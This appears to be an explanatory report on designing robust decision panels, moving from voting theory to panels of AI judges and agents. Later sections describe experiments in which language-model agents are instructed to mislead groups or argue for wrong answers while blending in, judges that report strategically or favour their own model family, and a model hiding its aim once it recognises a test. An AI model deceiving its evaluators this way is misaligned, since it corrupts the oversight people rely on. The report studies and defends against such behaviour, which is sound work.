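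Many common rules fail this standard, even though it sounds easy to meet. Suppose nine members need a two-thirds majority to approve a proposal, and every vote splits five to four in favour, with each member equally likely to be among the five. The panel rejects every proposal, and each member agrees with the decision only 4/9 of the time. All nine would be better off if the panel reversed every decision. Unanimity can do worse. If exactly one of five members objects each time, and each is equally likely to be the objector, each member gets their way only 20% of the time.

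Nakada and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule is robust exactly when it is a weighted majority with no negative weights and no possible ties. Under such a rule, the members who agree with any decision hold more than half of the weight. The weighted average of the members' responsiveness (how often each agrees with the decision) is therefore above one half whatever the probabilities, so at least one member's must be too. For any other deterministic rule, there is some set of probabilities under which nobody agrees with the decision more than half the time.

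With an odd number of members, simple majority is the only robust rule that treats everyone alike. With an even number, no such rule exists because votes can tie. Giving the chair a casting vote makes the rule robust but gives one member extra power.

A designer who knows something about future votes can relax the requirement. If the nine members are always either unanimous or split five to four in favour, with everyone equally likely to be on either side, the two-thirds rule meets the relaxed requirement as long as fewer than 90% of votes are splits.

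The test assumes honest votes and measures agreement, not accuracy. It also does little to help choose the weights, because the panel that gives its trusted expert 3.5 votes and everyone else one passes as easily as a panel with equal votes. It is more useful for deciding whether a supermajority requirement is safe. The theorem also requires judging all members' prospects by the same probabilities. If each member may hold different beliefs about future votes, the only rules that pass are those that make one member a dictator.

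### How large a colluding group a vote withstands

The breakdown number is how many colluders it takes to force a result. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how many voters can coordinate before a majority vote stops giving the majority what it would want if everyone knew the facts. In the paper's example, lawmakers vote on a policy that may raise or lower inflation. Most are doves, who want the policy only if it raises inflation, and the rest are hawks, who want it only if it lowers inflation. Each lawmaker has independent but imperfect evidence about the policy's effect.

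The researchers' theorem gives the largest size for which a large electorate has an equilibrium where the doves almost certainly get the right decision and no group below that size can gain appreciably by changing its votes. When the evidence is equally accurate in both directions, the formulas reduce to the figures below, which show the share of the whole electorate that a colluding group must stay under.

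| Majority's share of voters | Evidence right 70% of the time | Evidence right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| 55% | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| 65% | 20.0% | Any size |
| 75% | Any size | Any size |

The first figure comes from a case where 51% of voters are doves who follow their evidence, while half the hawks always vote yes and half always vote no. If the policy would raise inflation, it gets 0.51 × 0.7 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 60.2% of the votes. To defeat it, hawks who make up at least 10.2% of the electorate must switch from yes to no together. A smaller group can't change the result, so its members have nothing to gain by switching.

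This protection is fragile because it relies on the hawks splitting their votes. If every hawk instead votes for whichever option looks better on their own evidence, the policy gets only 50.4%. A group of hawks with just over 1.3% of the electorate could then defeat it by voting no regardless of their evidence. The theorem shows that a stable good outcome exists but doesn't guarantee that voters will reach it, and a designer can't count on opponents to cooperate. The result is also for large electorates, so it offers little guidance for a panel of five, where chance alone can overturn a ten-point margin.

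### Choosing the members

Sometimes an organisation can't change the decision rule but can choose who sits on the panel. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) shows that the organisation may do better with more biased members.

In this model, each expert privately assesses one aspect of a project, such as its chemistry or its engineering. The organisation cares equally about every aspect but wants the average quality to exceed a minimum, because any change is costly. Experts ignore that cost and may give extra weight to their own specialty. Their preferences range from valuing all aspects equally to caring only about their own. This partisanship is a bias towards a subject rather than towards approval or rejection.

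The effect of partisanship depends on how many yes votes the project needs. If nine of eleven experts must approve, an expert's vote decides the outcome only when exactly eight of the other ten vote yes. Those eight votes suggest the project is good, so an expert who cares about every aspect becomes less demanding about their own aspect. A partisan expert ignores this evidence and keeps a higher standard, which suits an organisation that is wary of change.

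In one example, eleven experts score their aspects from −1 to 1, with every score equally likely, and the organisation wants an average of at least 3/11. The table shows the lowest score at which an expert votes yes.

| Yes votes needed | Organisation's ideal standard | Least partisan experts | Most partisan experts | Best choice of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 | Least partisan |
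| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| 9 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | Most partisan |
| 11 | −0.33 | −0.83 | 0 | In between |

Under unanimity, fully partisan experts are too strict, because one slightly poor score blocks an otherwise excellent project. If only such experts are available, the organisation should reduce the panel from eleven to seven or eight, even though this leaves some aspects unassessed. Under simple majority, it should keep all eleven experts.

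To use these results, the organisation must know how partisan the candidates are, and in the model every member is equally partisan. Composition also matters less if some experts may not have had time to assess their aspect. Uninformed experts vote so as to leave the decision to the others, and under moderate voting thresholds informed experts then have no reason to depart from their own assessments. The model does not support appointing an expert who wants a particular outcome regardless of the evidence.

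### Track records an expert can exploit

The designer can also weight each expert by past accuracy. This works if an expert's behaviour stays the same, but a strategic expert may build a good record to exploit later.

Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A decision-maker repeatedly depends on an informant who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposed ones. Some decisions matter more than others. An enemy can gain by giving accurate information while little is at stake, to keep the decision-maker's trust, and then lying once a decision is important enough. The enemy loses all influence after the lie is discovered.

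A simplified example shows when an expert gains by waiting to lie. Suppose a panel follows an expert until it catches a lie, then ignores them. The panel makes ten small decisions, then one that matters *S* times as much. An expert who wants the panel to be wrong gains 1 for each small decision it gets wrong and loses 1 for each it gets right. If the expert lies on the first decision, they gain 1 and then break even on average because the panel ignores them. If they are honest ten times and then lie, they gain *S* − 10, so waiting is better when *S* is greater than 11.

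If every opposed expert waits for a large decision before lying, a perfect record on small decisions is no evidence about motives, because aligned and opposed experts have behaved in the same way. A panel that began with a 10% suspicion that an expert is opposed should still have it after the tenth correct answer. If half of opposed experts lie early, a clean record lowers the suspicion only to 5.3%.

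The record still shows how much an expert knows, and the log-odds formula turns that knowledge into a large weight. But the formula also treats accuracy on small decisions as evidence of honesty on large ones. If betrayal were equally likely on every decision, a hundred decisions without one would make a rate above 3% implausible. If the expert is waiting for a decision worth exploiting, however, those hundred decisions are no evidence of how the expert will act on the next important one. Even then, a single lie may not expose the expert, since an honest expert who is right 95% of the time is still wrong on one decision in twenty.

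An organisation should judge experts mainly on past decisions that mattered about as much as the one ahead. If there are few of these, it can include questions whose answers it already knows, as Guo and Kong note that managers do in crowdsourcing. This tests honesty only if the expert can't tell the test questions from decisions that matter. When a decision is obviously more important than anything in an expert's record, giving all experts equal weight is safer.

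## When the experts discuss before they report

The limits in the earlier sections on how far one expert can shift the decision all depend on the other experts' reports staying fixed. An expert who talks to colleagues before they report can change those reports too, and the limits then no longer hold.

Suppose four members of a panel of five favour yes and the fifth wants no. The fifth member's ballot can't overturn the majority, but if that member persuades two colleagues to switch, no wins by 3 to 2. Persuasion also increases one expert's influence when the panel combines scores. If the other four experts report 42, 48, 55 and 61, the fifth can raise the mean to at most 61.2 and the median to at most 55 by reporting the maximum of 100. If the fifth first persuades each colleague to add 10 points, those limits rise to 69.2 and 65. Persuasion shifts a weighted mean by the sum of each colleague's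 weight times the change in that colleague's report, so only the ends of the scale limit the total shift.

Even occasional persuasion can greatly reduce a panel's accuracy. On the panel whose members are each right 70% of the time, one member who always votes wrongly cuts accuracy from 83.7% to 65.2%. If that member also talks each colleague out of a right answer one time in ten, accuracy falls to 52.8%, or to 40.7% at one time in five.

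### When a straw vote makes members honest

Honest members don't always benefit from discussion. If five equally reliable members each have one yes/no finding, a majority vote already uses everything they know. Discussion helps when the voting rule ignores some of the evidence or when members hold different pieces of it.

A unanimity rule wastes evidence. The five reviewers who each judge an item correctly 80% of the time reach the right decision only about 76% of the time if approval must be unanimous and they vote strategically. Suppose they first hold a straw vote, a non-binding count in which each says whether they found a fault. If all are honest, everyone can see what the majority found and vote that way, and the panel is right 94.2% of the time, as it would be under majority rule.

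Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, challenged Feddersen and Pesendorfer's case for abandoning unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to their model, one at a time. With either addition, jurors can vote honestly in equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then performs better than any alternative rule.

The argument depends on the reviewers having similar aims, though not necessarily identical ones. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) summarises Coughlan's result that jurors reveal their information in the straw vote if and only if their preferences are close enough. Among the five reviewers, three clean findings make the odds 4 to 1 that the item is sound, and only two make them 4 to 1 that it is faulty. A reviewer therefore wants to follow the majority of findings if they consider approving a faulty item between a quarter as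 bad and four times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If all five reviewers are in that range, none of them has a reason to lie.

Now suppose one reviewer considers approving a faulty item ten times as bad, and so wants at least four clean findings. The final vote is by majority. If this reviewer finds no fault, saying so matters only when the other four are evenly split. That would make only three clean findings, one fewer than the reviewer wants, so the reviewer claims to have found a fault.

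Requiring unanimity shifts the incentive to lie from the strict reviewer to the others. The strict reviewer doesn't need to lie in the straw vote, because they can block the item in the final vote. But a colleague who found a fault may hide it so that the strict reviewer counts four clean findings instead of three.

*In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) shows that when members don't know one another's aims, honest discussion is an equilibrium only if members of every possible preference type expect most of the group to share their type. If everyone knows that a panel is divided four to one, the member in the minority can't expect this. Gerardi and Yariv describe a laboratory version of Coughlan's setup in which participants tended to reveal their information, though less fully than the theory predicts.

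### Why the voting threshold matters less after discussion

Gerardi and Yariv prove that if members can discuss without restriction before voting, all non-unanimous thresholds allow the same equilibrium outcomes. For example, any outcome that a panel of five can reach in equilibrium when approval takes two yes votes can also be reached when it takes three or four. An outcome here means a plan that gives the decision for every combination of private evidence.

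In the proof, the members settle on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. Under any of these thresholds, no single ballot can change a unanimous vote, so nobody gains by voting differently. Whether members tell the truth in the discussion depends on how the panel will use what they say, and the panel can use it the same way under each of them. Unanimity allows only some of the same outcomes, because one member can still refuse at the end. The result requires only one round of public statements and also covers plurality and Borda votes among several options.

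The theorem compares the outcomes that panels can reach, so a threshold may still affect which equilibrium the members settle on. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* stresses that the proof relies on everyone voting the same way, whatever they privately prefer. In an example from Gerardi and Yariv, twelve jurors have no private evidence, and nine want to acquit while three want to convict. If nobody votes for the option they like less, the jury convicts when three votes are enough and acquits when it takes four, whatever anyone says beforehand. To rule out such cases, Gerardi and Yariv assume that colleagues' evidence could persuade any member either way.

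Those are also the members a misleading colleague can persuade. Raising the threshold from three votes to four therefore gives a panel little protection if one member can persuade all the others.

How unanimity compares with other rules also depends on what members know about each other's preferences. Gerardi and Yariv describe a model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which three members have privately known preferences and send one round of simultaneous messages. Members shared more information and made fewer errors under majority rule than under unanimity, the opposite of Coughlan's ranking. A designer who can't establish that the members' aims are close should not rely on Coughlan's defence of unanimity.

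### One informed adviser

An expert can influence a panel without having a vote. In *Size of Committees Under Outside Influence*, Ghosh, Postl and Roy (2015) study an adviser who knows the truth and always wants option X. The voters all want the right option, and each has independent evidence. The adviser can't lie but can be vague, choosing in advance which situations will get the same announcement.

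Suppose X is right 60% of the time and each voter's evidence is right 80% of the time. The adviser's best plan is to announce in favour of X whenever X is right, and in a further 15% of all cases, in which Y is right. X is then right in 60/75, or 80%, of the cases with a favourable announcement. That is just strong enough to offset one voter's contrary evidence, so everyone votes for X. In the other 25% of cases, everyone votes for Y. The panel is right 85% of the time, however many voters it has.

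| Voters | Accuracy without the adviser | Accuracy with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 85% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 85% |

Adding members weakens a strategic expert who only votes, but it gives no protection here because the announcement makes everyone ignore their own evidence. The advice can still help a weak panel. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, and X right in 51% of cases, it raises accuracy from 64.8% to 66%. Analyzing an adviser willing to lie would require a different model.

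### A poll before the binding vote

A poll is a much narrower form of discussion, since members learn only how many people favour each side. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues analyse a poll followed by a binding majority vote in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025). Some voters always want yes, some always want no, and the rest want whichever option the facts favour. Neither fixed camp has a majority, and everyone knows how large the camps are and how reliable the evidence is. In equilibrium, a large group almost certainly makes the decision a fully informed majority would want, as it does with a single vote.

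In one such equilibrium with a poll, the open-minded voters report their own evidence, then vote for the option more likely to be right given the count. The fixed camps give no useful information, because each votes for its own side in the poll to sway the others. This does no harm if the others know the size of each camp and allow for it.

Han and colleagues tried the procedure on 40 AI voters deciding whether to hire a candidate. Five always wanted to hire, three never did, and 32 wanted to hire only a qualified candidate. Half the candidates were qualified. A voter had a good impression of a qualified candidate 80% of the time and of an unqualified one 60% of the time. Because even unqualified candidates usually make a good impression, those 32 should vote to hire only if at least 28 of the 40 say yes in the poll.

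| Voters | Correct decisions, one vote | Correct decisions, poll then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated: honest single vote, or the simple two-round strategy | 55% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model | 56% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, a model without extended reasoning | 50% | 48% |

With 50 votes per setting, DeepSeek R1's results were close to the calculated figures, while GPT-4o did no better with the poll than without it. When impressions were equally reliable for both kinds of candidate, both models always decided correctly under both procedures.

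A poll also limits how much one person can influence the others, because a secret partisan adds at most one vote and has no opportunity to argue. If one of the 32 secretly wants to hire everyone, the chance of hiring an unqualified candidate rises from 11.6% to 14.3% under the simple strategy.

### Experiments with groups of language models

Three experiments from 2026 let language models talk more freely, and each found a different kind of failure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number from 0 to 50. No agent had a preference among the numbers. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop.

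Even with no faulty agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of faulty agents. A single faulty agent made the success rate collapse, usually because the honest agents ran out of time and rarely because they settled on an invalid number. A panel that must talk until it agrees therefore gives each member a way to block a decision, whereas taking the median of the opening numbers would have produced a result at once. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the success rates are weak evidence about stronger ones.

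Agreement can also hide a loss of information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an opening position and some of the facts about an ethical dilemma or a news story, then tracked which facts remained in the agents' statements over three rounds of discussion. The experiments used GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on 710 ethical cases and 1,044 news cases. The agents' positions converged while 22% to 72% of the critical facts disappeared from their statements, depending on the model, the subject and who could hear whom.

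Much of this loss came from the interaction. On news cases, GPT-4.1 agents who all heard one another lost 67.8% of the critical facts, compared with 19.2% after three rounds without contact. The lost facts also mattered to the answers, as groups got 19.2% wrong on moral questions that a single model answered correctly when it had all the facts. GPT-5 decided which facts counted as critical, and human annotators agreed with it about 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

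Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to preserve the facts. Mixing models looks only slightly better. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news cases. Single-model groups in which everyone heard everyone kept an average of 56.2% (32.2% for GPT-4.1, 64.8% for Gemini 3 and 71.5% for Qwen 3.5).

One malicious member made the results worse. In the GPT-4.1 groups, 58.9% of final answers contained that member's misinformation, although GPT-4.1 had identified all of it correctly when given the full article. Only 12.6% of the groups that picked up the misinformation early had dropped it by the end.

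In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how one misleading member affects a group that needs to pool its evidence. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. No agent saw every move, but three of them together had enough information. The researchers ran 120 stories with each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, once with all five agents honest and once with a key witness misleading the group. The agents voted privately at each stage, and a majority meant at least three of the four agents other than that witness.

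| Stage | Correct majority, all honest | Correct majority, one misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 0% | 0% |
| After the opening statements | 61.7% | 12.2% |
| After three rounds of discussion | 72.5% | 14.2% |

The honest groups needed discussion, since more than three-quarters of their votes before any exchange were "unknown". But most of the gain and most of the damage came from the opening statements. In the misled groups, further discussion produced few extra correct majorities and turned much of the uncertainty into wrong majorities. A second witness still gave these groups the true location, and the other agents mentioned that evidence about as often as the misleading account but endorsed it far less.

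Removing the misleading member after the opening statements helped little. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the other four members reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories when the key witness left without saying anything, in 37 when the witness made a false statement and then left, and in 31 when the witness made a false statement and stayed for the discussion. The missing evidence therefore harmed the group's decisions much less than the false evidence did. The misleading agent had unusual influence in these tests because it knew the truth and was one of only two witnesses to the final move.

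### Sealed reports, shared evidence or two reports

Of these arrangements, only sealed reports without discussion keep the earlier limits on how far one expert can shift the decision. They suit a panel whose members all read the same file, such as AI judges who score separately, because each member can judge the file alone. Wan and colleagues' comparison with agents who had no contact supports this choice. But in Yan and colleagues' task, sealed reports alone never produced a correct majority, so they are a poor choice when each expert holds a different part of the evidence.

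A panel could instead let its members discuss evidence but not their scores or votes. The honest groups' large gain from opening statements suggests that members can benefit without arguing about the conclusion. This support is indirect, because none of the three experiments tested a ban on stating conclusions. Such a ban also wouldn't stop members from presenting false evidence. Yan and colleagues recommend separating first-hand evidence from repetition and checking where each claim came from. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared list of evidence so that facts aren't lost. Neither team tested its proposal.

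The third arrangement is to collect sealed reports, hold the discussion and then collect a second set, keeping both. The two-round voting results support it for members who can reason from a count, though members in that experiment saw only a tally and could not debate. The main advantage is that the organiser can apply the aggregation rule to each set and see what the discussion changed. If a vote goes from 4–1 in favour to 3–2 against, the organiser can see that two members switched and ask what evidence changed their minds.

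Changing a vote is not itself a sign of manipulation, since most agents in the honest groups had to change theirs to reach the right answer. The organiser needs to check the evidence behind a change, especially if several members rely on the same person's account.

When a wrong decision is worse than no decision, outsiders can also read the record and vote separately. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, three observers who read the misled groups' discussions reached 18 wrong majorities and 32 correct ones, while the participants reached 51 wrong and 31 correct. When the observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell further, but so did correct ones.

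If all the panel members work from the same file, the decision should be based on their first sealed reports, and any discussion should be used only to explain the result. If the evidence is spread among the members, the decision should be based on their second reports. But if the second reports reverse the first result, the new result should not take effect until someone outside the panel has checked the evidence behind it.

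## Setting up and checking a panel of AI reviewers

Language models now grade essays, computer code and the answers of other language models, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Some organisations combine the scores of several models. If the models all read the same file and report separately, the reach formulas for human experts apply unchanged. Counting the experts is harder, because the same model may fill several seats, or different models may make the same mistakes.

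### Who counts as one expert

If one fault or one person can change several seats at once, those seats should count as one expert. Suppose a five-seat panel decides by majority, and one model fills one, two or three of the seats. Each model is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and gives the same answer in every seat it fills.

| Seats the model fills | Panel's accuracy if the model is honest | If it always votes wrongly | Loss (points) |
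|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 34.3% | 44.1 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0% | 70.0 |

A model that fills three of five seats decides every case, and if the panel gives scores, it sets the median by itself. With two seats, it can put the median anywhere between the lowest and highest of the other three scores. Under the mean, each seat lets the model move the result by up to 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so it can move the result by up to 40 points with two seats and 60 with three.

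Two AI reviewers with different product names may run the same underlying model, so one faulty update can change both. Anyone who edits a prompt that all the reviewers share can alter every score at once, and so can a bug in the software that extracts the scores from the models' replies.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Even models from unrelated companies make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer.

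For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if one judge's errors give no information about the other's. The average correlation over all pairs, φ, determines the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's *k* correlated ones:

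effective number of votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Averaging *k* independent judgments divides the variance of the error by *k*. If the errors have a correlation of φ, this divides the variance only by *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), a formula from survey sampling. The formula is exact for averages of equally variable judgments and approximate for majority votes.

On the 1,000 main items, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such judges would be equivalent to about 1.95, and a panel of any size with this correlation to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

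| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

An organisation can identify the best judge only if it already knows the answers to some of the questions. The average judge was right just 67.5% of the time on the main set, so using a panel still protected against picking a poor one.

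Agreement among the judges was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the main items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had erred independently. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

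Drawing the judges from different families barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

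Weighting the judges by accuracy didn't help much either. It raised the panel's accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%, because reweighting can't add information that none of the judges has.

Most of these models now have successors, so anyone setting up a panel should measure its correlation instead of relying on Kohli's figure. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items with known answers.

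### What shared errors do to a lone saboteur

Shared errors make a panel less accurate, but they also reduce the influence of a single dishonest judge. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. In 40% of cases they all give one shared answer, which is also right 70% of the time, and in the other 60% they judge independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.4, and the five votes are worth about 1.9 independent ones.

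When the other four judges share a draw, they outvote a lone saboteur who always votes wrongly, so the saboteur can change the result only in the independent cases. The loss therefore falls from 18.5 points to 0.6 × 18.5, or 11.1 points.

| | All honest | One always wrong | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 |
| Judges who share a draw 40% of the time | 78.2% | 67.1% | 11.1 |

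Most of that difference arises because the correlated panel is less accurate to begin with. With a saboteur in one seat, the two panels are almost equally accurate.

A fault in three seats decides every case, whatever the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show which seats are likely to fail together. Models from two companies may make similar mistakes even though no single update could change both. Two seats from one company may have different records until a bad update affects both at once. Checking a panel therefore requires both the effective number of votes, to judge its accuracy, and the count of seats by family, to see who could control it.

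### Faulty scores and the geometric median

Some scores don't reflect any judgment. For instance, software may record a zero when it can't read a model's reply. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) examines how well different aggregation rules handle such faults when judges mark an answer on several criteria. It recommends the geometric median, which here means the set of marks with the smallest total distance from the sets the judges gave.

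A computer can find the geometric median by starting from the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average in which judges whose scores are far from the current result count for less. With one criterion and an odd number of judges, the result is the ordinary median. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) had already proposed the method for AI evaluators that mark answers on five criteria. The method requires a majority of the evaluators to be honest.

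Acharya and colleagues collected marks from 13 models on three sets of answers that already had reference marks. They then formed panels of three judges and gave each judge's marks on each answer a chance of up to 50% of being replaced with bad ones.

In one test, judges scored five criteria from 0 to 4, and the researchers replaced 30% of the sets of scores with random mixtures of 0s and 4s. For a panel of three fairly small models, the root-mean-square error was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. Taking the median of each criterion separately worked less well than the geometric median against this fault, but about as well against the other faults tested.

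The geometric median had little or no advantage over the mean in milder conditions. When the bad marks were all zeros, or mirror images of the correct marks, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.3. With no bad marks, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger. The mean was also slightly better when the replacement marks were imprecise but unbiased.

The paper's strongest claim is that if any judge is sometimes faulty, the mean has "unbounded bias", however many judges there are. The proof assumes that the faulty score can go off the scale and grow with the size of the panel, which cancels the benefit of averaging. If the panel rejects scores outside its scale, one judge of *N* can move the mean by at most the scale's length divided by *N*, or 1.33 points for three judges on a scale from 0 to 4. If every judge is faulty 30% of the time, the average bias is at most 30% of the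 scale's length, or 1.2 points.

The paper's most dramatic result also depends on off-scale marks. When the researchers replaced 40% of the marks with numbers of any size, the error was about 4,951 under the mean and 9.2 under the geometric median. Neither error is possible if all marks are between 0 and 4. A range check would have removed nearly all of the replacement marks before aggregation.

A range check doesn't catch an unreadable reply recorded as zero, because zero is on the scale. On average, 0.6% of replies were unreadable on one set of answers and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed 33% of the time. When a reply is unreadable, the software should ask the model again or leave its seat empty.

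With three judges, the geometric median can withstand one bad set of marks but not two. If each judge is faulty on 30% of answers, independently of the others, at least two are faulty on 21.6% of answers. That share would be higher if the judges tended to be faulty on the same answers.

Acharya and colleagues also report correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores, but these aren't comparable with Kohli's figures for errors. Two perfect judges' scores would have a correlation of 1, even though neither judge made any errors. To find the effective number of votes, whoever runs the panel should subtract the reference mark from each score and correlate the differences.

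### Why resistance to faults is not strategyproofness

The bad marks in these tests were random numbers or fixed patterns. A strategic judge would instead choose its marks based on the rule and the scores it expected from the other judges, and it can gain by doing so under the geometric median.

Suppose two judges give marks of (2, 5) and (8, 5) on two criteria, each scored from 0 to 10, and a third judge's target is (8, 10). If the third judge reports its target, the geometric median is (6.9, 6.2), which is 3.98 points from the target. If it reports (7.2, 10) instead, the median is (6.4, 6.4), which is 3.91 points away. The gain is small, but it shows that the geometric median isn't strategyproof.

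Taking the median mark on each criterion removes this opportunity if the judge cares about each criterion separately. If only the total mark matters, the panel should take the median of the judges' totals. The geometric median suits a panel whose main problem is faulty output on several criteria at once.

### Favouring a model's own family

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Acharya and colleagues list "self-enhancement" among the documented biases of single judges. Kohli's correlations within families measure whether related judges make the same mistakes, not whether they favour answers from related models.

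One precaution is to bar AI reviewers from scoring models made by their own company. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this when it scored 26 models on legal consultations with simulated clients, using GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. GPT-5.5 came first, and favouritism by GPT-5.1 can't explain that result because GPT-5.1 didn't score it.

Zhang and colleagues take the median when all three judges score a model and the mean when only two do. This can give different scores to work of equal quality. Suppose judges from companies X, Y and Z would score a memo 0.40, 0.60 and 0.62. The memo gets 0.60 if all three judges score it, but 0.50 if only the judges from X and Y do.

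| Author of the memo | Judges' scores used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 0.40, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.60 (median) |
| A model from X | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.61 (mean) |
| A model from Y | 0.40, 0.62 | 0.51 (mean) |
| A model from Z | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 (mean) |

The results differ by up to 0.11 although no judge favours anyone. Companies X and Y both have a judge on the panel, but only X avoids the harsh scorer, because that judge is X's own model and is recused from scoring X. Recusal also gives each remaining judge more influence. Either of two judges can move their mean by up to half the scale, whereas one of three can move the median only across the gap between the other two scores. A substitute judge from a fourth company would let the panel use the median throughout, though some judges would still score more harshly than others.

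A panel can measure favouritism by having every judge score every answer in a trial run. Suppose one judge gives answers from its own model family an average of 82, while the other judges give them 75. On all other answers, that judge averages 71 and the others average 68. The judge scores its own family 7 points higher than the other judges do, but scores the remaining answers only 3 points higher, so the estimated favouritism is 4 points. With five equally weighted judges, that adds 0.8 points to the family's mean score.

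Like the test for national bias in sport, this comparison understates any favouritism that the other judges share. The judge might also have a good reason to rate the answers highly, so the trial should include some answers whose quality the organisation can establish independently.

### Telling bias from strategy

If an honest judge has a steady bias of 4 points, the panel can subtract it, but a strategic judge that knows about the correction can add 4 points to its report to cancel it.

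One way to tell a strategic judge from a biased one is to have it score the same answers twice, with one prompt saying that the panel uses the mean and the other saying that it uses the median. Suppose the other four scores are 30, 50, 70 and 75, as in the report's first example, and the judge has access to them. A strategic judge aiming for a result of 60 reports 75 under the mean and 60 under the median. A judge that isn't strategic but scores 4 points too high reports 64 both times if its unbiased score would be 60.

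A judge that is trying to push the result as high as possible might report 100 under both rules. To detect this, the organisation can also tell the model in some prompts, but not others, that its score will count. Both tests need many repetitions because a model's scores can vary by chance or with the wording of the prompt. They also fail if the model recognises them as tests and hides its aim.

### Learning which seats to distrust

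A panel can use questions with known answers to identify unreliable seats. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) tested this on councils of three language models, which gave opening answers and then challenged or accepted one another's over two more rounds. The method estimates each seat's reliability and weights the seat by the log-odds, which can be negative. About 25 questions with known answers were enough to set the weights.

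The adversaries in the main test were language models instructed to argue for the most defensible wrong answer, support their allies and blend in. This is closer to strategic behaviour than randomly inserted scores, although the researchers gave the models their aim. The adversaries kept the same seats throughout, including while the method was learning the weights. The table shows accuracy on true-or-false claims.

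| Rule | No adversary | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Reliability estimated without known answers | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |
| One learned weight per seat | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Learned pattern of errors for each seat | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

The learned weights work even when the adversaries are in the majority, because a seat that is reliably wrong provides useful information. The adversaries' estimated reliability was about 0.2 and the honest seats' about 0.6, which give log-odds weights of −1.39 and 0.41. If two adversaries say yes and the honest model says no, yes totals −2.77 and no totals 0.41, so the panel chooses no.

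The known answers are essential. Without them, the method could rate the seats only by their agreement with each other, and it rated the two adversaries as the reliable ones.

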